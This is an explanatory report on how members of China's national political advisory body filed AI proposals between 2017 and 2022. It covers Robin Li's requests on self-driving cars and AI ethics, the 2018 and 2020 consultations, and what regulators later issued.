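# Artificial intelligence proposals in China's national political advisory body, 2017 to 2022

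## How CPPCC proposals work, and the 2017 plan for artificial intelligence

The National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's top political advisory body. It had about 2,150 members in the term that ran from March 2018 to March 2023. Members meet in Beijing every year and send the government written requests called proposals (*ti'an*). Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of these proposals after July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national plan for the technology. Between then and November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, members asked for support for the AI industry, ethical rules and laws, and limits on the use of face images and recommendation algorithms. Some of these members ran technology companies, including Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu.

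### An advisory body beside a legislature

The CPPCC works under the leadership of the Communist Party and cannot pass laws. The CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024) describes it as part of the "patriotic united front", the Party's alliance with people and groups outside its ranks. Members sit by sector: political parties, mass organizations, professions, ethnic and religious groups, and Hong Kong and Macao. In the 2018–2023 term, the economics sector had 130 seats and science and technology had 116. Eight minor parties, which accept Communist Party leadership and do not compete with it for power, held 377 seats. People from outside the Communist Party must make up at least 60 percent of every new committee.

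The National Committee's Standing Committee, rather than the public, chooses these members after each sector consults on names. *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* (Wiebrecht, 2024) describes tight control over this process at every level of the system. The Party's United Front Work Department leads an internal review, and political loyalty is a condition of entry. Among the candidates who pass, occupation seems to matter most.

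The CPPCC is separate from China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The two bodies hold their annual meetings together each March (in May in 2020), and the Chinese press calls the meetings the "two sessions". CPPCC members sit in on the NPC's session and discuss its documents but have no vote there, as Xinhua's *What to know about CPPCC in China's democratic process* (2025) explains.

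The two bodies also produce different papers. A provincial delegation or at least 30 NPC deputies can put forward a motion (*yi'an*), which may reach the legislature's agenda. A single NPC deputy can file a suggestion (*jianyi*), which goes to a government department for an answer. A CPPCC proposal cannot come to a vote. It resembles the suggestion in function and handling, according to *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* (2021) in Pekingnology, a newsletter that a Xinhua news agency employee writes in a private capacity.

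### From filing to reply

A single member can file a proposal, as can groups of members, the parties, people's organizations such as the trade union federation, and the CPPCC's own special committees. They can file at any time and without limits on scope, though most proposals arrive during the annual session. Individual members write the great majority of proposals, and accounted for 89.9 percent of those accepted at the 2026 session (People's Daily, 2026).

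A party screens its proposals before submitting them to the CPPCC. Before the 2022 session, the China Democratic League, one of the eight minor parties, chose 45 proposals from more than 300 submitted by its committees and provincial branches. It chose them for their quality and their fit with recent Communist Party decisions and the current five-year plan, according to China Daily's *CDL Central Committee to submit 45 proposals to annual session of CPPCC* (2022).

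The Committee for Handling Proposals, one of the special committees, then screens the proposals. It checks that the requests are clear, specific, practical and feasible, according to one of its officials, cited by China Daily. Of the 5,865 proposals received in 2026, the committee accepted 5,005, merged 451 with others and turned the remaining 409 into "opinions and suggestions", a lesser category.

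The proportions were similar in the years when AI was a new subject. Members submitted 6,117 proposals between the 2021 and 2022 sessions, and the committee accepted 5,039 of them, or 82 percent, according to gov.cn (2022), the central government's website. Acceptance means only that a proposal goes forward for an answer. China Daily reported that the committee accepted 23,818 of the 29,323 proposals submitted over the whole five-year term.

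Most accepted proposals go to ministries. In 2020, State Council departments took the lead on 4,115 of them, 84.9 percent of the total, and the rest went to the supreme court, the chief prosecutor's office, provincial governments and other bodies. If a proposal's subject involves several departments, more than one may have to respond. According to Wiebrecht, the department has five months to respond.

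The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), a provincial regulation that follows the national one, formally requires the department that receives a proposal only to deal with it and reply in writing. In practice, Wiebrecht writes, replies are long. The department usually sets out the current state of the law, what it has already done, the obstacles and what it intends to do next.

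Two replies that Pekingnology translated show how much responses vary. Members had asked the National Health Commission to open assisted reproduction to single women. The commission refused egg freezing for women who want to delay childbirth, citing health risks, disagreement among researchers and the danger of commercial abuse. The securities regulator agreed with a proposal to tighten company law, including a power for courts to cancel obviously unfair shareholder resolutions, but promised only to work with the legislature on the change.

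Members rate the reply and the department's attitude on a form, and a dissatisfied member can ask for further talks. The ratings count in officials' performance reviews, which gives officials a reason to be thorough and polite. CPPCC leaders also follow up on a few key proposals in person. In late 2020 Zheng Jianbang, a vice-chairman, visited the Ministry of Science and Technology to check its progress on a key proposal about AI, according to China Daily's *AI proposal spotlighted in Zheng Jianbang's visit to MOST* (2020).

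None of this obliges a ministry to do what the member asked. The CPPCC cannot legislate or overrule a department, and a department can meet its duty to reply by refusing and giving reasons. In March 2022, officials announced that departments had "handled" 99.8 percent of the year's accepted proposals. That figure measures completed paperwork and does not show how many requests the government granted.

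### The biweekly consultation

The CPPCC's second channel is the biweekly consultation, a meeting where selected members and outside experts discuss a single subject with officials from the ministries responsible for it. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, 114 such forums took place between the founding of the People's Republic and the Cultural Revolution, which ended them. The National Committee revived the meetings in October 2013 after a gap of 47 years.

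China Daily's *Consultative sessions promote understanding* (2016) reported that by early 2016 the CPPCC had held 46 consultative sessions with more than 900 members and experts. Organizers invited people who disagreed. At a session on nuclear energy, a physicist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that China's technology was too immature and that the country should limit the number of plants, while the head of the China Institute of Atomic Energy wanted more of them. Yu Zhengsheng, then the CPPCC's chairman, credited another session with settling the question of injury insurance for construction workers, which he said had been open since he was construction minister around 2000. Ministries did draft guidance on it, but the claim that the session settled the question comes from Yu himself.

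The biweekly sessions are now held about once a month. China Daily's *CPPCC National Committee holds 279 consultative activities during 14th Five-Year Plan period* (2025) counts 57 of them in a planning period that began in 2021. Because there are so few sessions and thousands of proposals a year, a session on a subject is a far better sign than a proposal that the subject has the leadership's attention. The CPPCC held a session on AI ethics and law in December 2020.

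### What research has found about influence

Members claim only modest influence on policy. One wrote in China Daily's *Role of top political advisors in policymaking* (2017) that over 15 years, officials making policy had considered about 10 percent of his proposals. His main example was the rule allowing all couples two children, which he noted many other members had also requested.

Wiebrecht's study is the largest attempt to measure how the government responds to proposals. He studied the provincial conference of Hainan, an island province in the south, because it was the only province that published departments' replies. He drew a random sample of 2,473 proposals from the 5,446 filed between 2005 and 2019. The sample contained 9,589 separate suggestions. Three coders graded the reply to each suggestion on a five-point scale. A 1 meant that the department rejected the suggestion on its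 merits, a 2 that it was sympathetic but had no money, a 3 that it was still studying the matter, and a 4 that it offered vague support. A 5 meant that the department reported carrying out the suggestion or said how and when it would.

Grade 4 was the most common result, well ahead of grade 5, so members in Hainan typically received a friendly answer that committed the department to very little.

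Wiebrecht then tested which features were associated with better grades. Proposals that cited existing laws did better in all four of his statistical models, and those with statistical evidence did better in three. Communist Party members had no advantage. Entrepreneurs did about as well as government officials, while academics did worse, though not in the years after 2012. Members of the conference's leadership did better than ordinary members. Technical departments such as finance, water and environmental protection were more open to suggestions, and the police were among the less open.

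If national ministries behave in the same way, a technology executive who sends a technical ministry a proposal backed by figures should expect a favourable reply, and a member who asks the police to restrain their use of cameras should expect a less favourable one. But this extrapolates from one province. A more important limit here, which Wiebrecht acknowledges, is that a favourable reply does not show whether the member changed the department's mind or asked for something it already planned to do. He also did not check whether departments kept their promises.

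### Gaps in the record

The evidence is less complete at the national level than in Hainan. Pekingnology knew of no central place where the two bodies publish suggestions and proposals. Ministries post many replies on their own websites, but these do not reproduce the whole proposal and often omit the member's name.

Dong (2020), in *国新办:防控疫情期间 代表委员提出400余件建议提案*, reported from a government briefing that in 2019 State Council departments published more than 6,200 replies, adopted over 3,000 points from NPC deputies and CPPCC members combined, and issued some 1,500 related policy measures. These totals can't be used to calculate a success rate for CPPCC proposals, because they combine the two bodies and count individual points, and one submission may contain several.

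For many AI proposals, the only surviving account is therefore a press report or a release from the member's company. Both tend to cover well-known people and quotable requests, and to appear when the member files the proposal, before any ministry has replied.

English-language reports use inconsistent names for these requests. *State Council handles 7,162 proposals, 3,281 motions in 2019* (Zhang, 2020) used "proposals" for the NPC deputies' suggestions and "motions" for the CPPCC members' proposals. China Daily's *Proposals play key role in creating policies* (2025) used "proposals" for the deputies' requests and "suggestions" for the CPPCC members'. The seat a person held is therefore a more reliable sign of which body a request went to than the word in a headline. Pony Ma, the head of the internet company Tencent, was an NPC deputy, so his requests on technology were not CPPCC proposals,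 even when reports place them beside Robin Li's.

### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. The plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), set goals for three dates.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Ethics and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
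| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms; capacity to assess and control AI safety |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

The industrial targets required the core industry to grow nearly sevenfold between 2020 and 2030. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was behind in high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Its remedies included tax relief for small firms and start-ups, opening public data to companies, open-source sharing, and new research bases headed by leading companies. Executives in the CPPCC could present requests for their own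 industry as ways of carrying out national policy.

The State Council's plan set firm dates for progress on AI law and ethics but defined the content loosely. It called for research into civil and criminal liability for AI, privacy, and a system for tracing who is responsible when something goes wrong. It also called for faster work on safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. The State Council wanted to supervise algorithms from design to use and to impose tougher discipline for data abuse and privacy violations. The plan left open which rules would come first and how strict they would be, so CPPCC members could press for particular ones.

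The plan's aims could conflict over face recognition. The State Council made promises on privacy in the plan, which a CPPCC member could later cite to argue for limits on collecting face images. But it also promoted video analysis and biometric identification, the recognition of people by their faces or other bodily features, as tools for policing and public security, so a department that wanted more cameras could cite the plan's chapter on public safety.

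The plan also makes it hard to tell whether any later proposal influenced policy. The government had committed to AI regulations by 2020 and laws by 2025 before members of the new term filed any proposals, so a rule that appeared on schedule after a proposal might have been issued anyway. The evidence would be stronger if a ministry credited the member in its reply, or if a later rule contained a specific provision that the member had requested and the plan lacked.

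## Support for industry: Robin Li's proposals and the April 2018 consultation

Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of Baidu, was in his fifth year as a CPPCC member when the State Council released its AI plan. His name first appeared on the membership list that Xinhua published in February 2013, as the Taipei Times (2013) reported. His March 2017 proposals show what he wanted from the government four months before he could cite the plan.

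### Missing children and traffic lights, March 2017

Li filed three proposals that year, all on AI. In one, he asked the government to use face recognition to find missing children. According to *2017年两会前瞻* (张, 2017), he wanted the State Council's General Office to coordinate the police and civil affairs ministries. They would develop a face recognition model for this purpose, build a national database of missing children, and connect face recognition to security and traffic cameras. He argued publicly that some abductions remained unsolved for lack of leads. He said Baidu's software could match a photograph of a small child with one from years later, such as the picture on a school identity card.

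Li also proposed traffic lights that would measure the flow of cars through image recognition and adjust in real time, starting with demonstration projects. Cities updated the timing of conventional lights only every few years, according to *Harness AI to help tackle tough issues, says Baidu's Li* (He, 2017). Baidu had run a trial near its own offices, using machine learning to recommend new timings to the traffic authority. Li said average waits had fallen noticeably, but gave no figures. Baidu stood to gain from both ideas as a supplier.

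His remaining proposal was a national action plan to spread AI through the economy, with more open industry data and support for a group of internationally competitive AI companies. The State Council released a national plan that July, but Li's request probably didn't prompt it. He reported that the government already had a three-year AI programme running to 2018, under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

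Li did claim one success. Weeks before the 2017 session, the NDRC had chosen Baidu to lead a national laboratory for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Li told reporters that this was a response to "China Brain", one of his earlier proposals. If he was right, his proposal had brought his own company a state-backed role, but he is the only source for this claim.

He also said that in 2016 he had asked the government to open low-altitude airspace so that more flights would run on time. The aviation regulator had sent him a long answer about the measures it was already taking, much like the replies that Wiebrecht later studied in Hainan.

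### The requests of March 2018

Li brought four proposals to the 2018 session, the first of a new five-year term. China Daily's *Robin Li seeks support for AI open platform at two sessions* (2018) named three of them: state support for AI open platforms, faster legislation on self-driving cars, and preferential policies for companies in Xiong'an, a new city the government is building near Beijing. Li told reporters that over the next five years he would look for topics outside information technology and the internet, but he continued to file proposals about AI.

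An open platform is a company's set of AI tools and computing services that outside developers can use. Li wanted preferential funding and tax policies to encourage companies to open their platforms, and he wanted the state to foster several strong national ones. He argued that open platforms would become more influential, and that wider access would improve China's AI and its use in other industries. Baidu already provided AI technology to other firms through its cloud business, so it was an obvious candidate for such support. Smaller firms might well benefit from shared tools, but Li proposed giving the public money to the platforms' owners.

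This request also followed existing policy. The State Council had promised open-source sharing in its 2017 plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the main regulator of the technology industry, had then promised in its three-year action plan for the AI industry (2017) to help leading companies work with smaller ones.

Li was more specific about self-driving cars. China Daily's *Baidu's Li calls for investment fund to boost self-driving sector* (2018) reported that he wanted a national investment fund for the industry and subsidies for people who bought intelligent vehicles. He asked the authorities to settle the conditions for operating self-driving cars, license suitable companies and encourage qualified ones to start services. Baidu had an immediate interest in these measures because it planned to begin mass production and trial operation of self-driving minibuses with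 the bus maker King Long by the end of July 2018, and to launch cars with three Chinese carmakers in 2019.

Li based his public case on competition with the United States. He said that more than 20 American states had self-driving laws, while in China only Beijing and Shanghai had rules even for testing. He argued that China's policies had to keep up with the technology or its companies would fall behind. He also called for stronger security against hackers.

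He Shanshan (2018), in a survey of self-driving law titled *自动驾驶立法研究报告*, also listed Chongqing among the cities with test rules, but found that China had no standards for self-driving cars, so manufacturers had no legal way to get approval to make and sell them. Zeng Zhiling, a car industry consultant, told China Daily that safety concerns also called for more time and testing before mass production.

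Li asked for more flexibility on personal and corporate income tax in Xiong'an. He argued that Shenzhen and Shanghai's Pudong district, two earlier development zones, owed much of their success to national policy. Any company with operations in Xiong'an would have gained from lower taxes, so this request had less to do with Baidu's products than his other two requests did.

### The consultation of April 20, 2018

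The new National Committee chose AI for its first biweekly consultation, titled "the development of artificial intelligence and countermeasures". Wang Yang, the CPPCC's chairman, presided. Members and outside experts met officials from bodies including the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Xinhua's *Top political advisor asks for improvements to consultation sessions* (2018). Scholars and business leaders had also joined members in research for the meeting, a CPPCC spokesman later said (Fan 2019, *Highlights of the CPPCC National Committee news conference*).

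The discussion covered the overall state of AI, scientific innovation, industry, talent supply, and law, ethics and public concerns. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the members shared the view that AI was a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth. They said China had made breakthroughs in some core technologies and its leading companies were growing fast, but it still lagged behind developed countries. It had too few major original results, and its infrastructure, regulations and technical standards needed work.

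The State Council had already acknowledged most of this in its 2017 plan. The choice of subject is more informative than the members' remarks, because the CPPCC gave AI the first session of the term. Xinhua named none of the members who spoke and reported no commitments by the ministries. There is no evidence that Li attended. The CPPCC took up the industry again on July 31, 2026, with a consultation on "AI Plus", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

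### Self-driving cars from 2018 to 2022

Li returned to transport in every year of the term. The table sets four of his requests beside what regulators allowed at the time.

| Date | Li's request | What regulators allowed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Licences for suitable companies; faster legislation | Road tests under local rules in a few cities; national test rules followed in April |
| March 2019 | Standards for cars and roads that exchange data | Road tests; Baidu had more than 50 licence plates for self-driving vehicles |
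| March 2021 | Faster commercial use | Road tests and, in some cities, demonstration rides; draft national rules barred commercial transport |
| March 2022 | Cars without a safety supervisor; a revised road traffic safety law | Driverless trials in some cities; a national pilot in November 2023 still required an operator in the driver's seat |

The ministries of industry, public security and transport jointly issued national test rules in April 2018, a month after Li's first request. By October, Baidu and seven other companies had permission to test in Beijing, according to a city government report on the year's road tests. This gave Li part of what he wanted, but he had also asked for licences to run services. The short gap between his request and the rules is weak evidence that he influenced them, because regulators were already moving in this direction before he filed. The city of Beijing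 had published its own test rules in December 2017.

In December 2018 the Chinese government (2018) set a goal for highly automated cars to be in large-scale use in particular settings by 2020. Li's March 2019 proposal covered road infrastructure. He wanted standards for wireless communication between vehicles and infrastructure, a system for sharing traffic data, and smart traffic lights and parking, first in well-prepared cities and then nationwide (Fan, 2019, *Baidu chief calls for intelligent transportation solutions*). He had also proposed smart traffic lights in 2017. Baidu had related plans, and Li said that residents of Changsha, in central China, would be able to hail its driverless taxis in 2019 (Dou, 2019, *Baidu Plans to Run Commercial Self-Driving Pilots This Year, Robin Li Says*).

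Fan (2020) reported in *Baidu chief calls for greater use of AI, 5G in more sectors* that Li had again called for smart transport systems that year, along with new AI infrastructure, more training of AI specialists and wider use of Chinese-controlled open-source deep learning technology. By 2021 he had added a climate argument. China Daily's *Baidu's Li makes a case for using emerging tech to sustain innovation* (2021) quoted him as saying that commercial self-driving and smart transport would ease congestion and help China meet its carbon targets.

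The industry ministry had published draft rules two months earlier, in January 2021, Xinhua reported. Under the draft, companies could carry passengers and goods in demonstrations, but only after at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of tests without an accident or traffic offence on the vehicle's part. They could not run commercial transport services, and a driver had to sit inside the car, ready to take over. Guangzhou and Changsha had already gone further, allowing tests with nobody in the driver's seat.

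According to the ministry's explanatory note to the draft (2021), the ministries began revising the rules in November 2019, after surveying local tests. In April 2020 they studied the experience of several cities and of companies including Baidu, and in June they collected 223 comments from 37 organizations. They justified the changes by the needs of the industry and by a State Council instruction on improving the business environment, and did not mention any CPPCC proposal. Baidu thus had direct contact with the officials drafting the rules, so even where the rules changed in its favor, Li's proposals may have added little to what the company was already telling regulators.

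In March 2022 Li asked the state to guide and support local governments in allowing self-driving cars onto the road without a safety supervisor, the person who watches the system and can take control. He also wanted pilot zones where fully self-driving cars could carry people, and a faster revision of the road traffic safety law to give large-scale commercial use a legal basis, according to China Daily's *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022). Removing the supervisor mattered commercially because a taxi company saves little by automating the driving if it still has to pay someone to sit in each car.

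Asking for help through local governments made sense because cities were moving faster than the ministries. In a 2021 letter about a proposal from members of Shenzhen's city-level CPPCC, the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology reported a demonstration line for fully driverless taxis. It also said the city had been drafting a local law since October 2020. Beijing set up a special policy zone in 2021 and then issued rules for driverless tests and a commercial trial of self-driving rides, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology.

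The national ministries were slower. In November 2023, 20 months after Li's request, four of them announced a pilot for highly automated cars, but they required a safety operator in the driver's seat, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) noted.

The revision of the road traffic safety law took longer still. A draft with a chapter on autonomous vehicles had its first reading at the NPC Standing Committee in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). It makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for dealing with any traffic violation that occurs while the car is driving itself. Legislators took up the subject more than four years after Li raised it, and the industry had changed greatly by then. Companies had logged just over 2 million kilometres of road tests by the time of the 2021 draft rules. By August 2026 they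 had logged over 220 million, and an industry of that size would have needed a law even without Li's proposal.

### Other members' requests

Other executives in the CPPCC asked for policies related to their own businesses. China Electronics News (2019) interviewed several of them at the 2019 session. Liu Wei, the head of a Guangzhou company that sold face recognition and video analysis, filed one proposal on using AI to make schools safer and another on using it in charity and welfare. Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the security company 360, wanted the state to join telecom operators, research institutes and private security firms in a shared "network security brain" against cyberattacks.

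Wang Xiaochuan, the chief executive of the search company Sogou, asked the government to open more public data, starting with medicine, education, care for the elderly and law. He also called for faster passage of laws on personal information and data security. Li made a similar request for medical data that year. He wanted the National Health Commission to standardize electronic patient records and, with legal safeguards, let companies and researchers use them to develop AI.

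Yan Wangjia, who ran the security company Venustech, told Science and Technology Daily (2018) that smart-home manufacturers should open their platforms so that different brands of device could work together. She also said the industry needed better protection against hackers. This second point suited her company's business, although the weaknesses she described were real.

In 2021 the China Association for Promoting Democracy, one of the minor parties, made a proposal with a different emphasis. The party complained that AI companies treated the huge amounts of data they collected as private property, and that users had no good way to defend their rights. It still wanted the industry to grow, and suggested secure platforms where companies could train AI on shared data without seeing it. But it asked for a dedicated AI law, guards against monopoly and a rule that companies could claim rights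 only over anonymized data, as China Trade News (2021) reported.

### Missing replies, and Li's departure

No reply from the industry or transport ministry to any of these AI or self-driving proposals has come to light, and it is not known whether the science ministry answered any of them. Without the replies, it is impossible to tell which requests the ministries accepted or why they rejected others.

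At a briefing by the State Council Information Office (2018), the industry ministry's chief engineer, Zhang Feng, said the ministry had dealt with 1,095 submissions from NPC deputies and CPPCC members in 2017, the year before Li's 2018 requests. He said that everyone who made a submission was satisfied with the result, and that the submissions had directly prompted dozens of policies. His examples included policies on electric cars and the use of the internet in manufacturing, but none on AI.

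The transport ministry gave a fuller account of one case, shared bicycles. It had received 14 submissions, some of them about the safety of users' deposits. Officials invited deputies and members to join their research, and the resulting guidelines encouraged companies not to take deposits and required them to keep any they did take in special accounts. This is the ministry's own account, but it connects the concern about deposits to a specific rule. There is no comparable account for Li's requests.

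Li's membership ended with the term. *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March* (Yeh, 2023) reports that he was not among the 2,172 names on the list for the next National Committee, published in January 2023. Wang Xiaochuan was no longer a member either. Bloomberg linked the changes to the government's distrust of private internet companies and its new focus on chips. Chen Tianshi, the chairman of the AI chip maker Cambricon, was among the new CPPCC members. Bloomberg also wrote that Li and Tencent's Pony Ma had championed key policies that the government later adopted, but gave no examples. The closest match for Li is the national test rules of April 2018, though Beijing and Shanghai had already issued their own local rules before he filed his proposal.

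## Ethics and law: the 2019 proposal and the 2020 consultation

In March 2019 Robin Li filed a proposal on AI ethics and presented its ideas in a speech to the full CPPCC session. In December 2020 the CPPCC held a biweekly consultation on AI ethics and law. Between 2019 and 2022 the state issued ethical principles, ethical norms and binding rules on AI-generated media. These met several of the CPPCC members' requests, though most of the work had begun before the members asked for it.

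### Robin Li's proposal and speech

In his speech on March 10, 2019, Li said that machines were already close to humans at recognizing speech and faces, and better than people at some tasks, according to China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019). He said they would drive cars, diagnose illnesses and teach in the future, and so might partly replace people in making decisions. He also said that China led the world in AI research and use, but that its discussion of AI ethics had only just begun.

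Li mentioned public worries about whether AI was safe and controllable, whether it would replace people, and how to divide responsibility between humans and machines. He also said that companies could combine personal information with records of people's behaviour to serve them better, but that misuse could expose private data, as Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reported. His comments on privacy surprised some observers. A year earlier he had caused an online backlash by saying that Chinese people were willing to trade data privacy for convenience, according to South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics*.

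Li wanted government departments to bring together AI companies, industry users, the public and experts from different disciplines. They would research AI ethics, agree on principles for security, privacy and fairness, and produce guidelines. Leading companies would set an example by building the principles into their content recommendation, self-driving car and virtual reality products. He also wanted China to draw on its traditional culture to help write global principles, including limits on where AI could be used.

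Li asked for guidelines, and China Daily's account of the speech mentions no new law, regulator or penalties. In 2018 he had asked for faster legislation on self-driving cars, which would have opened a market to Baidu. A strict law on data could have restricted Baidu's business, so guidelines that leading companies helped to write were the safer choice for it. The company had already shown some interest in the subject by joining the Partnership on AI, an international group that works on the technology's benefits and risks, in October 2018. It was the group's first Chinese member (Partnership on AI, 2018).

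Li also said that people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because the technology had not reached that stage and never would. China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019) reported no argument for this prediction, which is somewhat at odds with his expectation that machines would take over some human decisions. His requests dealt with privacy, fairness and the safety of products that companies were already developing.

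According to Meng (2019), in *China's tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*, Pony Ma used his submission to the NPC to ask the government to strengthen ethical regulation of AI, big data and gene editing, while Li dealt only with AI.

### How original the proposal was

Li acknowledged in his speech that the 2017 plan had set 2020 as the date for the first ethical norms. Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, had also raised the subject on October 31, 2018, at a study session of the Politburo, one of the Party's top leadership bodies. Politburo members hear an expert lecture at these sessions, and leaders use them to signal priorities to lower officials.

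Gao Wen, a Peking University professer who sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, gave the lecture. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report shows that Xi spoke mainly about research, industry and public services. But he also called for interdisciplinary work on AI's legal, ethical and social questions, and for laws and ethical principles to keep its development healthy. Four months later, Li made a very similar request for government-led interdisciplinary research.

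Other bodies had also taken up the subject:

- In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, lectured the NPC Standing Committee on AI's development and social impact. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, is an English translation of the lecture.
- In January 2019 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up a committee to draft ethics guidelines.
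- On March 4, 2019, six days before Li's speech, an NPC spokesman said that the legislature's five-year plan already included several laws relevant to AI. CGTN's *China to legislate on personal information protection, AI* lists laws on data security and personal information, and a revision of the law on scientific and technological progress.

Separately, the science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance in February 2019, according to Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), or in March, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Even if March is right, the ministry had probably started preparing before Li spoke.

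Of the committee's seven members, five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one from the online retailer JD.com and one from the face recognition company Megvii. This resembled the mix of experts and companies that Li had proposed, but the committee included no one from Baidu and no representative of the public.

On June 17, 2019, the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI". They covered fairness, privacy, safety and international cooperation, all of which Li had mentioned. The committee wanted people to have a better way to withdraw permission for the use of their data. It also called for "agile governance", in which the authorities keep adjusting their methods as the technology develops. The principles carried no penalties. A year later the committee's head, Xue Lan, said that more companies had adopted internal policies based on them, but that firms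 needed to do more, especially on users' privacy (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*).

Li's speech therefore can't explain why the state took up AI ethics. The speech may have mattered more inside the CPPCC, whose spokesman had talked eight days earlier about AI as a way to support the rest of the economy. Fan reported no remarks from him on ethics.

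### The survey of September 2020

The CPPCC's Committee on Social and Legal Affairs took up AI ethics and law in 2020. Two vice-chairmen of the National Committee, Chen Xiaoguang and Wang Yongqing, led its members on a survey of the eastern provinces of Anhui and Jiangsu from September 13 to 18. China Daily's *Committee on Social and Legal Affairs explores AI-related ethical and legal issues* (2020) is the main account of the trip.

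The group visited AI companies in Suzhou and Wuxi, saw self-driving technology at car manufacturers, and met officials from the two provinces. The group included Shen Weixing, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school, and Zhao Zhiyun, who directed an AI research centre at the science ministry. Members also discussed biometric data and who owns the data companies collect.

Members identified liability for accidents as a legal problem. They worried that as people rely more on AI to help them decide, a machine may make a decision without anyone noticing. If that decision causes an accident, the designer, the producer, the distributor and the user could all be liable. The systems are complex and their behaviour is uncertain, so it is hard to determine which party was at fault.

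The group nevertheless assumed that AI was still "weak", meaning that machines could complete the tasks people gave them but had no sense of autonomy. Liability is still a problem under this assumption, because a machine without autonomy can cause an accident whose origin is hard to trace. But the assumption suggests that the law should look for a responsible person or company and need not treat the machine as responsible.

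Zhang Dafang, a member of the CPPCC's Standing Committee, favoured self-regulation and said it was good for companies to set up ethics committees. Megvii had already set one up in July 2019, its chief executive, Yin Qi, told Xinmin Weekly (2020). He described unresolved conflicts between AI, ethics and the law as "time bombs" that could destroy a company. When Megvii brought face recognition to the financial industry five years earlier, he said, there were no standards or laws to follow. SenseTime, another AI company, had formed its committee in January 2020, according to its *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022).

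These committees show that companies saw a risk to their business, but a company's own account can't show whether its committee ever stopped a product. Zhao Zhiyun said that companies were busy staking out territory and badly lacked self-discipline. She wanted the government to encourage well-behaved companies, press the others to improve, and set boundaries and standards for all. She thought legislation should provide only basic, broad criteria.

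Members also disagreed about how far to legislate. Some wanted laws against the abuse and leakage of data from self-driving cars. Lyu Zhongmei, a vice-chairwoman of the committee, called for rules on data security and privacy. Wei Qingsong, another CPPCC member, urged caution about any comprehensive AI law. He said legislators first had to fully consider the boundary between public and private rights, and that rigid laws made too early would stifle innovation.

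Wei's warning applied mainly to a single law for all of AI. It is a weaker objection to a narrow law on a known harm, such as the sale of leaked data, because legislators can describe that harm without predicting how AI will develop. Waiting to legislate also leaves liability unsettled, so people injured by a self-driving car can't be sure whom to sue, and careful manufacturers don't know what standard they must meet.

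Chen Xiaoguang led a further field survey in Beijing on October 15, China Daily (2020) reported.

### The consultation of December 23, 2020

The CPPCC then devoted its 45th biweekly consultation of the term to AI ethics and law. Wang Yang, the CPPCC's chairman and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, presided. Eleven members spoke, and nearly 60 others gave their views through an online platform.

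Xinhua's *China's political advisors discuss AI ethical rules, laws* (2020) reported that the advisors asked for laws on face recognition, autonomous driving and speech synthesis (software that produces artificial human speech). They also wanted more research on property rights in data, greater responsibility for companies that hold personal information, and international cooperation on ethical rules for AI.

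These requests went further than Li's in 2019 because members now wanted laws as well as principles. But they wanted laws for particular uses of AI, and Xinhua did not report a request for one comprehensive law. This narrower focus was compatible with Wei's warning.

Wang called for using AI to strengthen Chinese science. He said AI's ethical and legal problems needed a "dialectical, historical and comprehensive" approach, which did not commit him to any particular law. He also urged exploring a management framework that suited China's conditions and protected the people's interests and national security. Xi had named the same two interests at the Politburo session in 2018, so Wang was restating the leadership's position. Xinhua did not report any ministry promising to act on the members' requests.

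### What the state issued afterwards

Nine months after the consultation, on September 25, 2021, the science ministry's expert committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The text contains six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021). Suppliers must tell users clearly when a product uses AI. Users may refuse an AI service, leave it at any time or stop the system. Developers should strengthen ethical review when they collect data and design algorithms.

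The committee also partly answered the survey's question about liability. It wrote that humans always bear final responsibility and that suppliers should plan how to compensate losses. But it did not set penalties or say how to divide responsibility among the designer, the manufacturer, the seller and the user, the problem that members had found difficult. It left government departments, companies and universities to write their own more detailed rules.

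The committee stated that the norms implemented the 2017 plan and built on its own 2019 principles. It did not mention the CPPCC. CPPCC members may have contributed when the committee asked for opinions on the draft, but the plan and principles it cited predate the consultation.

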